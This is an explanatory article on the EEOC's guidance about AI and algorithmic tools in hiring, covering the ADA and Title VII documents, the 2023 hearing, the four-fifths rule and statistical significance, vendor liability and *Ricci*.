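# Jocelyn Samuels and the EEOC's guidance on AI in hiring

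## What was the EEOC's AI initiative, and which laws did it rest on?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the US federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. In October 2021 its Chair, Charlotte Burrows, began an initiative on artificial intelligence (AI) and "algorithmic fairness", aimed at the software employers use to find, score, reject and monitor people. The initiative produced two explanatory documents for employers, one in May 2022 on disability and one in May 2023 on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, sex and some other traits. Jocelyn Samuels, then Vice Chair, supported the work and explained it in public until President Trump dismissed her in January 2025.

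The initiative applied existing statutes to new software and created no new law. Its reach therefore depended on what those statutes required and what the commission could do about violations.

### The commission

Congress set up the EEOC in Title VII and gave it five seats. The President nominates the commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. They serve staggered five-year terms, so a new President usually inherits commissioners chosen by predecessors but can name the Chair immediately. President Biden did so in January 2021, making Burrows Chair and Samuels Vice Chair while Republicans still held three of the five seats.

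The three Republican commissioners were Janet Dhillon, Keith Sonderling and Andrea Lucas. Dhillon left in November 2022, leaving two Democrats and two Republicans. Kalpana Kotagal, a Democrat, took the empty seat in August 2023, and Sonderling left a year later. The Democrats had no majority when either of the AI documents came out.

Most of the agency's work begins with a charge, which is a formal complaint from a worker or applicant. Staff investigate, and if they find reasonable cause, they must try to settle with the employer. If that fails, the EEOC may sue a private employer. Any commissioner can also file a charge without waiting for a complaint. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, pointed to this power at the EEOC's public hearing *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (January 2023). He said that people do not come to his firm to report that an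 algorithm turned them down, because they have no way to find out.

Title VII allows the EEOC to issue only procedural regulations, so the agency cannot write binding rules on what counts as discrimination by race or sex. It can write binding rules on discrimination under the disability and age statutes. On race and sex, it can publish its interpretation of the law and go to court, where a judge may disagree.

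### What the law already required

Title VII prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers employers with at least 15 workers, as well as unions and employment agencies. Lucas asked at the hearing whether an AI vendor could count as an employment agency, which would bring it under the law. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thought some could, depending on what they build and how employers use it.

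The simplest violation is disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. One of Kim's first cases as a lawyer was against a temporary-work agency that sent only white receptionists to customers who asked for them. She said software can produce the same result without anyone stating the preference, if it learns the pattern from an employer's past hiring.

Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power had kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina plant. It required a high-school diploma for the better-paid departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men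 in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees with neither a diploma nor a test score were doing the better-paid jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful whatever the company's motives, because they excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the work.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A case now has three steps, and at each one witnesses at the hearing saw a problem with AI or an opportunity to use it.

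1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. If nobody can separate the parts of the hiring process for analysis, the worker may attack the process as a whole. Samuels asked Klein how this works when thousands of pieces of data feed one prediction. He called it a very challenging problem, since the AI may be only one link in a chain of hiring steps.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Kim argued that a bare statistical correlation should not be enough. A model might favor people who seem unlikely to take breaks from employment, for example, and so work against women of childbearing age or people with disabilities.
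3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Manish Raghavan of MIT described one model with 90% accuracy and large gaps between groups in selection rate (the share of a group's candidates whom the tool selects), and another with 89.5% accuracy and much smaller gaps. Ordinary training picks the first. Developers can instead tell the computer to search for the second.

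The last step may be easier for a worker to argue about software than about a paper test, because a developer can generate and compare many versions of the software with little effort. However, the worker may not get to see those versions.

For evidence on the first two steps, employers and courts often use the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines explain how to check a hiring procedure for adverse impact, with the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, and how to validate the procedure. Validating a test means gathering evidence, to professional standards, that it measures or predicts something important for a specific job. An employer can show that scores predict job performance (criterion-related validity), that the test is a sample of the work (content validity), or that it measures a trait the job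 requires (construct validity).

Lucas thought the 1978 guidelines covered algorithms. She cited the 1979 questions and answers that accompanied them, under which the guidelines apply to all selection procedures, including interviews and education requirements. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, agreed that they applied but thought they had fallen behind the law and the social science. They also predate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 and do not deal with disability.

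The ADA forbids discrimination against a qualified person with a disability. It also requires the employer to offer a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change that lets the person apply for or do the job, unless the change would cause undue hardship. Kelley Drye, in *EEOC Guidance Tackles AI and Other Advanced Technologies in Employment Decision Making*, contrasted the ADA's more individual questions with the group effects at issue under Title VII. Gary Friedman, a lawyer for employers, told the hearing about a client that hires compliance staff using a 45-minute online test of research and writing. An applicant with an anxiety disorder might research and write well but fail because of the time limit, even if the test affected every racial group alike.

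### The launch

Burrows announced the initiative on 28 October 2021 at an event called Genius Machines 2021. In the EEOC's press release (2021), she granted that these tools had "great potential to improve our lives", but warned that they could hide and prolong bias or create new barriers to jobs. She said that algorithmic bias fell within the commission's existing priority of tackling systemic discrimination, and that the law applied whatever the technology. She also promised to help employers benefit from the tools lawfully.

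The agency planned five activities:

- set up an internal working group to coordinate the effort
- hold listening sessions with the people and organizations concerned
- gather information on the adoption, design and impact of hiring and other employment technologies
- identify promising practices
- issue technical assistance on algorithmic fairness and the use of AI in employment decisions

The initiative built on earlier work. The commission had held a public meeting on big data at work in 2016, and its systemic investigators had trained on AI earlier in 2021. Guidance also had support in both parties. Sonderling, a Republican, said in a September 2021 interview that employers needed it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Proskauer also described an earlier letter about whether the EEOC could study hiring technology without an individual charge.

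The EEOC then held the listening sessions. Its archived initiative page, *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative* (2025), lists one on disability in February 2022 and an event on recruiting and hiring that September. The initiative covered "algorithmic decision-making tools", the agency's term for software that scores, ranks, screens or monitors applicants or employees, whether or not it uses AI.

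The fifth item, technical assistance, is the EEOC's term for a publication that explains existing law. Littler's *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Employment Selection* explained that the full Commission does not vote on such documents and that they lack the force of law. An employer could ignore one without breaking any rule, but still had to follow the statute it explained.

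The Chair approved both AI documents for release without a commission vote. Given the commission's partisan split, a vote would have needed at least one Republican to pass. Samuels therefore did not vote on either document, and their existence is not evidence that she wrote them. Her connection to them is that she supported the initiative and argued for it publicly.

### The hearing of January 2023

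The commission held its AI hearing on 31 January 2023, and about 2,950 people attended online, according to HR Dive. Burrows wanted "to raise awareness of the promise but also the risks" of automated tools, the CHRO Association reported in *EEOC Hearing Focuses on AI Discrimination*. She also wanted to make sure the EEOC did its part, from educating employers to taking them to court.

Twelve witnesses spoke. Four were professors and one was a researcher at the Brookings Institution. Three came from advocacy groups: the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and AARP, which represents older Americans. The other four were Klein, Friedman, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, and an industrial psychologist who specializes in employment tests.

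No witness came from a company that makes the software, and Sonderling said so in his opening statement. TechTarget's *EEOC hearing on AI bias criticized as one-sided* quotes him as saying the hearing was "curiously missing representation" from the people who build and sell these products. He said that no witness had ever designed, sold, bought or implemented such a program. He also wanted a public comment period before any further action on AI, "unlike the last time", referring to the 2022 disability document. Lucas agreed with him about the vendors, arguing that if they contribute to the problem, the commission has to deal with them directly. Hours later, during a discussion of badly designed application forms, she said she wished some users or developers were in the room.

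Neither Burrows nor Samuels answered the complaint directly, but Samuels established that one witness, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had worked with an AI vendor. She asked him what vendors test for. He said they test for what the guidelines name and then stop, because further results might expose them to liability. Burrows kept the record open for 15 days and invited written comments from anyone.

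Sonderling was right on the narrow point. The commissioners heard about vendors' methods from people who had worked with vendors, interviewed them or advised their customers, and no vendor was there to confirm or dispute the testimony. TechTarget could not tell whether vendors had stayed away or the EEOC had not asked them. The broader charge that the hearing was one-sided is weaker. The Center for Workplace Compliance, in *EEOC Hearing Focuses On Risks In Using Artificial Intelligence In Employment Context* (2023), described the witnesses as "academics and worker advocates", which leaves out Friedman and Crenshaw, who both spoke up for the benefits of AI. The law firm NT Lakis, in *EEOC's Recent Public Meeting on AI Dominated by Critics*, also worried about the balance of the witness list but found the testimony generally informative.

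### Enforcement

On 25 April 2023 Burrows and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on automated systems. The four agencies committed to enforcing existing laws, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC, DOJ, CFPB and EEOC Release Joint Statement on Enforcement*. The statement gave the EEOC no new powers. In the CFPB's announcement (2023), Burrows promised to use her agency's powers "where necessary" to stop AI becoming "a high-tech pathway to discrimination", a phrase she had also used at the launch. The following month she asked all EEOC staff to attend training on spotting AI issues in their cases, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2024).

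People usually cite iTutorGroup as the case from these years, though it is an odd fit. The EEOC sued this group of three companies, which sold English lessons to students in China, in May 2022, a week before the disability document came out. It sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. According to the EEOC (2023), the companies programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States as a result. HR Dive reported that one woman applied with her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later, she submitted the same application with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

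iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, payable to the rejected applicants. It had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by then. If it ever starts again, it must invite those applicants to interview.

The EEOC's case against the tutoring firm seems better described as one about hiring technology in general than about AI. Rejecting everyone born before a certain date takes one line of ordinary code and no machine learning. Seyfarth Shaw placed the case within the agency's scrutiny of hiring technology, "even technology that does not involve artificial intelligence", and the EEOC's own announcement of the settlement mentions only software. Bloomberg Government, however, called it the agency's first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring in *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023), and Insurance Journal described the software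 as "powered by artificial intelligence" in *Tutoring Firm Settles EEOC's First Bias Lawsuit Involving AI Software* (2023). Because rejecting applicants by birth date is disparate treatment, the settlement left open how the three-step test applies to a model that derives its own criteria.

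## What did the May 2022 disability document tell employers, and how was it received?

The initiative's first legal document was the EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), a set of 16 questions and answers that came out on 12 May 2022. The EEOC listed three common ways in which an employer could violate the ADA with an algorithmic decision-making tool:

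- failing to provide a reasonable accommodation that a person needs for the tool to rate them fairly and accurately
- screening out a person with a disability who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation
- asking about disability, or carrying out what amounts to a medical examination, before making a conditional job offer

A single tool can do all three. The employer does not have to intend any of it, as the law firm Dechert stressed in *ADA Ex Machina* (2022). The employer is also often responsible even when a vendor built or runs the tool.

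The Justice Department, which enforces the ADA against state and local government employers, published a companion document, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, the same day. It is shorter and covers the same topics in plainer language. It also warns about tools that compare applicants with an employer's successful staff. Employers have historically excluded people with disabilities from many jobs, so the comparison group may include few of them. The department told employers to check their tools for screen out before use and regularly afterwards. The document was still online in July 2026.

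### Asking for an accommodation

An applicant asks for an accommodation by telling the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower their result. They do not have to mention the ADA or use the word "accommodation". The employer must respond promptly and, if the disability is not obvious, may ask for medical documents, which it must keep confidential and store apart from the personnel file. If the documents show that the disability might make the test harder to take or less accurate, the employer must offer another format or a more accurate assessment, unless that would cause significant difficulty or expense ("undue hardship").

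The EEOC gave the example of a knowledge test that applicants take with a keyboard or trackpad. Someone with limited use of their hands may know the answers but struggle to enter them, especially under a time limit. The employer could let that person answer aloud. If it cannot make the test accessible, it must consider another way of testing the same knowledge, but it never has to lower its standards for the work.

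Some applicants deal only with the vendor that runs the test. Telling the vendor counts as a request for accommodation, and if the vendor wrongly fails to act on it, the employer is probably liable even if it didn't know about the request. The EEOC suggested that employers have vendors forward every request promptly, or require them by contract to provide accommodations on the employer's behalf.

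### How screen out works

Unlawful screen out has four parts:

1. The employer uses a selection criterion, such as a minimum score or a chatbot's rule for rejecting people.
2. A disability stops someone from meeting the criterion or lowers their result.
3. That person loses a job opportunity as a result.
4. They could have done the essential functions of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if the law requires one.

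An employer has a defence if it can show that the criterion, as applied, is job related and consistent with business necessity, and that a reasonable accommodation would not solve the problem. Safety criteria have a different defence. The EEOC put this in an endnote, where it is easy to miss. Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* described any disadvantage to a qualified person with a disability as a violation, without mentioning the defence.

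In one of the EEOC's examples, which doesn't require AI, a chatbot rejects everyone who reports a long gap in employment, including an applicant who had stopped work for medical treatment. In another, video software judges people's problem-solving ability from the way they speak and gives a low score to someone with a speech impediment.

### Validated and "bias-free" tools

The EEOC used two further examples to explain why evidence that a test worked might not be enough to protect an employer.

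A company might test memory with a video game and require a score of 90%. A blind applicant could not see the game to reach that score, so the company would reject them even if they had an excellent memory. The company may have studies showing that the game is a good test of memory for most people, but those studies are little evidence about someone who cannot play it. The company could probably show that the job requires a good memory, but it would have a hard time defending the game when it could have tested the applicant's memory by ear.

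The second applicant has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and scores badly on a test of the ability to ignore distractions. The test may correctly predict that the applicant would struggle in the employer's ordinary open office. However, the employer may have to provide a quiet workstation or allow noise-cancelling headphones, and the test does not predict how the applicant would do under those conditions. The EEOC noted that such tests are often designed to find people who resemble the employer's most successful workers, who probably work under typical conditions.

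The two cases need different remedies. An accessible memory test would solve the blind applicant's problem, but the applicant with PTSD might get the same low score on a more accessible distraction test, because the mistake is in what the employer concludes from the score. In both cases, the validation evidence can be sound for applicants in general and still mislead the employer about the individual applicant.

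Claims that a tool is "bias-free" have a similar weakness. They typically mean that the vendor compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool to reduce any gap. The EEOC gave several reasons why this does not settle the matter for disability:

- Each disability is different. People with disabilities could do as well as everyone else on average while one of them fails because they cannot see the screen. The Department of Justice made a similar point about a state agency whose technology is fair to blind applicants but not to applicants with autism or epilepsy.
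- When an employer or vendor tries out a tool on current staff, it generally has no way to know who has a disability, so it cannot calculate the averages reliably anyway.
- A vendor that calls its test valid may only mean that it meets the Uniform Guidelines, which do not cover disability.

In 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Aon, a large vendor of hiring tests. According to the ACLU of Florida, the complaint alleges that Aon deceptively markets its tests as "bias-free" when they discriminate against people with disabilities.

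### Questions about health

Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may not ask questions likely to reveal a disability or seek information about an applicant's impairments or health. The ban covers software as well as interviewers, and an employer can violate it even if the applicant has no disability. The main exception is for documents that support a request for accommodation in the application process.

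The EEOC said a personality test could lawfully ask whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic", even though the answer might be related to mental health. But if someone with major depression answers no and is rejected because of it, the employer may have screened that person out unlawfully.

### Duty and advice

The EEOC mixed statements of law with "promising practices", which were only advice. The table separates them.

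| Subject | What the ADA requires | What the EEOC advised |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Provide it when someone asks and needs it, barring undue hardship | Invite requests at the start, train staff to recognize them, and allow retests after a poor result |
| Content of the test | Do not unlawfully screen people out | Measure only abilities the job truly needs, and measure them directly |
| Format | Offer an accessible version or alternative to a person who needs one | Choose tools that work for as many disabilities as possible, and try them out with users |
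| Information | No express duty to explain the tool | Tell people in plain language what the tool measures, how, and what could lower their score |
| Health questions | Ask none before a conditional offer, apart from the exception above | Have the vendor confirm that the tool asks none |

For example, an employer filling a report-writing job can measure ability directly by judging applicants on their writing. The EEOC advised against scoring applicants on how closely their personalities resemble those of successful report writers, since a disability may give a good writer an unusual personality profile.

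Lawyers and advocates disagreed about how much information the ADA requires employers to give applicants. Akin Gump told employers in *EEOC Issues New Guidance on Disability Bias and Algorithmic Employment Assessments* (2022) that the ADA does not require the level of transparency described in the EEOC document, though a New York City law soon would. Upturn argued in *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*, a January 2024 letter to Burrows that it signed with the ACLU and four other groups, that employers cannot comply with the ADA without giving people enough notice to ask for accommodations.

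Akin Gump seems right about the text of the law, and the letter concedes that no current law explicitly requires disclosure. But the advocates have the stronger practical argument. In one of the EEOC's own examples, an employer secretly rates staff partly on keystrokes per minute. A blind employee who dictates to the computer gets a poor rating and loses a promotion, without knowing there was a reason to ask for an accommodation.

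### The reaction from employers' lawyers

Some employers' lawyers liked the document. One wrote on JD Supra that it was short and easy to read, even for the "tech-challenged", and that it was really about hiring, despite its broader title.

Paretti, Ray and Mrkonich, writing for Littler, which represents employers, were more critical. In *EEOC Issues Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Americans with Disabilities Act Considerations*, they thought the EEOC had raised more questions than it had answered. They objected that the chatbot example ignored how most employment gaps have nothing to do with disability. This is probably true, but it does not help employers much, because the claim would come from someone whose gap was caused by a disability.

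Paretti and colleagues made a stronger point about whether the chatbot could ask applicants to explain the gap. The EEOC did not say whether that would be a forbidden question about disability. If it is, the employer has no easy way to find the people it should not reject. Paretti and colleagues thought a broad question should be lawful because people take time off for many reasons, which fits the EEOC's test of whether a question is likely to reveal a disability. A cautious employer could instead tell everyone that accommodations are available and ask whether they need one, which the EEOC had expressly approved. But that works only if applicants realize that the gap could count against them.

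They also complained that the EEOC allowed employers to ask about optimism and then effectively withdrew that permission. The two rules do not really conflict, because one limits what an employer may ask and the other limits what it may do with the answer. Still, an employer gains little from asking a question if it cannot safely score the answer, so it makes sense to drop the question unless optimism matters for the job.

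Finally, Paretti and colleagues warned that the ADA's requirements might make AI tools "vastly more complicated and legally fraught". They may be right, but the EEOC did not create those requirements, which would have applied equally to an employer that gave the same tests on paper.

### The reaction from advocates and researchers

Advocates for privacy and disability rights were pleased, though most wanted more. On behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Geoghegan and Winters (2022) praised both agencies in *EEOC and DOJ Put Employers on Notice of Algorithmic Discrimination Risks*. They thought the documents rightly put more responsibility on the companies using the tools and would push those companies to demand more from vendors. They urged the agencies to bring enforcement cases quickly, but admitted it was unclear which tools companies were using and how those tools worked,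 which would make such cases hard to find.

Brookings also hoped the document would affect the market, since it gave employers questions to ask before buying a tool, such as whether the vendor had checked if the traits the tool measures correlate with particular disabilities. If enough customers ask, vendors have a reason to check. The American Association of People with Disabilities also applauded the document.

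At the January 2023 hearing, Suresh Venkatasubramanian cited the document as one of the "guardrails" already available for hiring technology. In *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, he asked the EEOC to apply the same approach more widely, with further guidance and recommended questions for developers. He had some connection to the agency's work, having co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The EEOC was among the agencies consulted on the Blueprint, which presented the disability document as an example to follow.

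Scherer (2023), in *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age*, called the document "a great first step" and wanted the full Commission to turn its advice into enforceable rules, which would have needed at least one Republican vote. He wanted a rule that tools measure only what the job requires, and guidance that a correlation with job performance is not enough without some explanation of why it exists. He also asked the EEOC to explain how to test for impact and validity under the ADA.

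### Sonderling's call for public comment

At the EEOC hearing, Sonderling demanded public comment, a step the agency had skipped in 2022. The HR Policy Association made a similar request in its written comments, according to the CHRO Association, arguing that an open process would help any guidance clarify the rules rather than make them more complex.

The best defense of publishing the 2022 document without public comment is that it created no new duties, and that skipping a formal process let the EEOC publish it sooner. The agency had also held a listening session on disability three months earlier, but that did not let people comment on a draft. An employer's lawyer reading a draft would probably have asked about the example of a chatbot that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment. Even a non-binding document influences what cautious employers do, so there is a reasonable case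 for letting them point out problems first.

The advocacy group Upturn and its co-signers also wanted a more formal process, but for nearly the opposite reason. They asked for guidance backed by a vote of the full Commission because courts would be more likely to adopt it and employers to take it seriously.

### Later research with disabled applicants

In *Screened Out* (2024), Luria, Scherer and colleagues asked 17 people with disabilities to try up to eight simulated hiring tests each between November 2023 and May 2024. Eleven were hourly workers or likely to seek hourly work, and six were lawyers or law students. Nine could not complete at least one test because of a disability, and another seven scored below the fifth percentile on at least one.

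The results resemble the EEOC's memory game example. Only two of the seven participants with vision disabilities could finish an arithmetic game, and they scored in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. Most blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One blind participant got through a balloon-inflating game only by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks. A participant with a brain injury who takes depositions and argues motions in court scored in the 4th percentile on one game.

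One of the two test platforms offered 25% extra time as an accommodation, and the other offered nothing specific. Most participants thought it would be very hard to complete the tests without revealing a disability, either through their scores or by asking for help. This is a problem for the EEOC's approach, which relies heavily on people coming forward. The confidentiality rules limit what an employer may do with medical information, but the applicant still has to disclose it to a stranger who is deciding whether to hire them.

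The study was small and had no comparison group of people without disabilities. Luria and colleagues also used practice sites run by test-preparation companies, and could not confirm that employers' versions were the same. A real employer might have offered accommodations separately. The study is therefore good evidence that these barriers exist, but it does not show how common they are or whether employers followed the EEOC's advice.

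Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, held focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled job seekers about AI-scored video interviews. All of them viewed the systems negatively. One worry was that software that detects disabilities automatically takes away their choice of when to disclose. Kameswaran and colleagues described ADA guidance on AI at work as "nascent", found nothing specific on automated detection, and called for a ban.

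In the 2022 document, the EEOC wrote that an employer would violate the ADA if, before making a conditional offer, it used a tool that could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions. The document did not discuss detecting conditions from video. The agency had removed it by the time the study appeared, as The National Law Review reported.

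## What did the May 2023 Title VII document tell employers, and how was it received?

On 18 May 2023, a year after the disability document, the EEOC published *Select Issues* (2023), seven questions and answers on Title VII. It is much narrower than the earlier document. It covers only whether a tool for hiring, promoting or firing people has an adverse impact, the first step of a disparate-impact case, and leaves out validation, intentional discrimination and every other statute. An employer could use it to find out whether a tool rejected too many women, but not whether the employer could defend that tool in court.

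In the EEOC (2023) announcement, Burrows encouraged employers to keep checking whether their technology could lead to discrimination. She said the document would also help the developers who design that technology.

### Why a scoring tool counts as a selection procedure

The Uniform Guidelines apply to "selection procedures", so the EEOC first had to show that software can be one. The guidelines define the term broadly, as any "measure, combination of measures, or procedure" that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. Résumé scanners, chatbots that reject applicants and games that produce a "job fit" score all meet that definition. The EEOC included tools that only inform a decision, so software can qualify even if a manager makes the final decision.

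The EEOC also recognized adverse impact on people with a combination of traits. For example, a tool could select women overall and Asian applicants overall at normal rates but still reject most Asian women.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

In the EEOC's example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 of the White applicants (60%) and 12 of the Black applicants (30%) advance. The selection rate for Black applicants is therefore 50% of the rate for White applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80% is a substantial difference, so the result could be evidence of discrimination.

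The rule ignores how many people applied, which matters because small groups produce large gaps by luck. A test of statistical significance takes the numbers into account. The EEOC mentioned such tests without working one through, but a common version, the two-proportion z-test, is short:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. In the EEOC's example, 60 of 120 people advance, so p is 0.5. The gap between the rates is 0.30 and the denominator is about 0.097, so z is about 3.1. If the groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap at least that large would occur about twice in a thousand tries. The usual cutoff is a z of 1.96, which corresponds to one chance in twenty.

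In this case the two methods agree. They can also disagree in either direction, as two invented illustrations show:

| Case | Selected from each group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC's example | 48 of 80 and 12 of 40 | 50% | Fails | 3.1 | Yes |
| Illustration A: many applicants | 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000 | 90% | Passes | 7.1 | Yes |
| Illustration B: few applicants | 5 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 60% | Fails | 0.9 | No |

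The employer in illustration A passes the rule even though it selects 500 fewer people from one group than from the other. The employer in illustration B fails, but selecting one more person from the second group would have raised the ratio to 80%.

The EEOC therefore called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that it might not accept compliance as proof that a tool was lawful. It cited three appeals court decisions:

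- In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit rejected the argument that passing the rule proves there is no adverse impact.
- In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit refused to use the rule for a test with a large sample. The case was about testing police officers' hair for drugs. More than 98% of Black officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, so the ratio was far above 80%, but the gap was still statistically significant.
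- In *Howe v. City of Akron* (2015), the Sixth Circuit described the rule as its starting point and said it had used other statistical tests as well.

The EEOC gave another exception to the rule, for employers that discourage some groups from applying. If an employer's reputation keeps most Black candidates away, the few who do apply might be selected at a high enough rate to satisfy the rule, and the employer would benefit from its own discrimination.

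Employers' lawyers noticed the change of emphasis. Seyfarth's *EEOC Issues Technical Assistance Guidance On The Use Of Advanced Technology Tools* (2023) described it as curious, since the agency had historically championed the four-fifths rule and many vendors had built their bias audits around it. The 1979 questions and answers on the guidelines told employers that federal agencies would normally use only that rule. However, the same answer made an exception for large numbers of selections, which employers mainly buy screening software to handle. The EEOC's position was legally sound, even if vendors had some reason to feel misled.

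Significance tests have a weakness too, because in large samples even a slight difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of about 4.5. Seyfarth sensibly suggested that audits look at both statistical significance and the size of the gap.

Scholars objected more broadly to how computer scientists use the rule. Watkins, McKenna and Chen argued in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022) that the field had treated one part of the law as the whole, and that popular software for checking fairness had spread the mistake. Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim, who had both testified at the EEOC's hearing, argued in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that the rule would often miss practices that deserve scrutiny and flag others that do not. They also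 warned that developers could game any comparison of selection rates by training a model to satisfy it. For example, a developer could reach 80% by advancing members of the lower-scoring group more or less at random, which would do little for the best-qualified people in that group.

The EEOC's document addressed the first of these complaints by telling employers that passing the four-fifths rule is not a defense. It did not address gaming. It suggested that employers ask vendors whether they used the four-fifths rule or a significance test, but a developer can train a model to pass either.

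### Responsibility for a vendor's tool

Most employers buy these tools from vendors. As in the disability document, the EEOC said an employer may be responsible for a tool that a vendor built, or one that a vendor runs with authority to act on the employer's behalf.

The EEOC suggested that employers ask a vendor, at a minimum, whether it has checked whether its tool causes a substantially lower selection rate for any protected group. If the vendor expects a lower rate, the employer should consider whether the tool is job related and consistent with business necessity, and whether an alternative would meet its needs with less impact. The employer could still be liable if the vendor wrongly says there is no problem.

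A vendor's assurance can therefore help an employer choose a product, but it is a weak legal defense. The vendor's figures may also come from other companies' applicants, who could differ from the employer's own. Seyfarth advised employers to vet tools before using them and audit the results afterward. That is reasonable for a large company, but Upturn and its co-signers pointed out in their January 2024 letter that smaller businesses often lack the expertise or money to check a vendor's claims.

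### Less discriminatory algorithms and *Ricci*

In the last of the seven answers, the EEOC noted that developing an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well. An employer's failure to adopt a less discriminatory version that it considered during development "may give rise to liability".

This advice follows from the final step of a disparate-impact case, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives. The choice between Raghavan's two models from the hearing is the kind the EEOC had in mind. The EEOC did not say how to decide whether a model that is half a percentage point less accurate still counts as "comparably effective." The advice could also discourage developers from looking for alternatives, because a developer that never looks leaves no record of having turned one down.

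Employers also face a risk in the other direction, because changing a test to benefit one race may discriminate against another. Because of this risk, Paretti, Mrkonich and Ray, in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, told employers to consult a lawyer before modifying a tool. The EEOC addressed the risk in one sentence of the document's final footnote, which cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

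In that case, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and no Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates, well below four-fifths, but the Court held that this was not enough on its own.

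Title VII also contains a flat ban, which Congress added in 1991, on adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The EEOC's document does not mention it. Taken together, these rules treat an employer's options very differently:

- Choosing the less discriminatory version before anyone applies is the safest. The majority in *Ricci* said employers may consider, at the design stage, how to give everyone a fair opportunity.
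- Changing the tool for future applicants is generally allowed, according to the EEOC. Nobody has yet earned a result that the employer is taking away.
- Cancelling results that applicants already have requires the strong evidence that New Haven lacked.
- Adding points for one group, or giving it a lower passing score, is illegal even if the aim is to remove an adverse impact.

The EEOC's advice is therefore sound if employers read it as advice about designing a test. It is less safe for an employer that scores everyone and then finds that one group's selection rate is 50% of another's. To follow the advice safely, that employer would need evidence that the test was not job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative, and the document does not explain validation.

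A harder case arises when a developer uses race data to train a model but scores every applicant by the same formula. No applicant's score depends on their own race, so this looks more like designing a fair exam than adjusting its results. However, the developer chose the formula partly for its racial effects, and the Court in *Ricci* was considering a conventional exam. Removing an irrelevant criterion for everyone, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, would be easier to defend.

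### Too little for both sides

Employers' lawyers mostly thought they learned little from the document. Paretti and colleagues did not find "particularly trenchant insight" in it, and Seyfarth called it a reminder that existing law applies to new technology, though still an important read. The EEOC itself wrote that the document was not new policy. Paretti and colleagues thought the commission's even partisan split had probably limited what it could do.

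In their January 2024 letter, Upturn and the other groups called the two AI documents "an important first step" but wanted much more detail. They asked the EEOC to explain which kinds of training data are risky, how often employers should retest a tool, and how to tell whether a less discriminatory alternative is comparably valid. They also wanted guidance on software that monitors and manages workers, which the 2023 document covers only where the software affects decisions such as promotion and firing.

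The groups also wanted employers to collect data on everyone whom job-advertising software evaluates, whether or not they apply. A selection rate counts only applicants, so if an algorithm shows a job advertisement mainly to men, the women who never saw it are left out of the calculation, and the employer's ratio may look fine. Collecting the extra data would make the figures more accurate, but it would be a large new duty, and employers may not be able to get the data from the advertising platforms.

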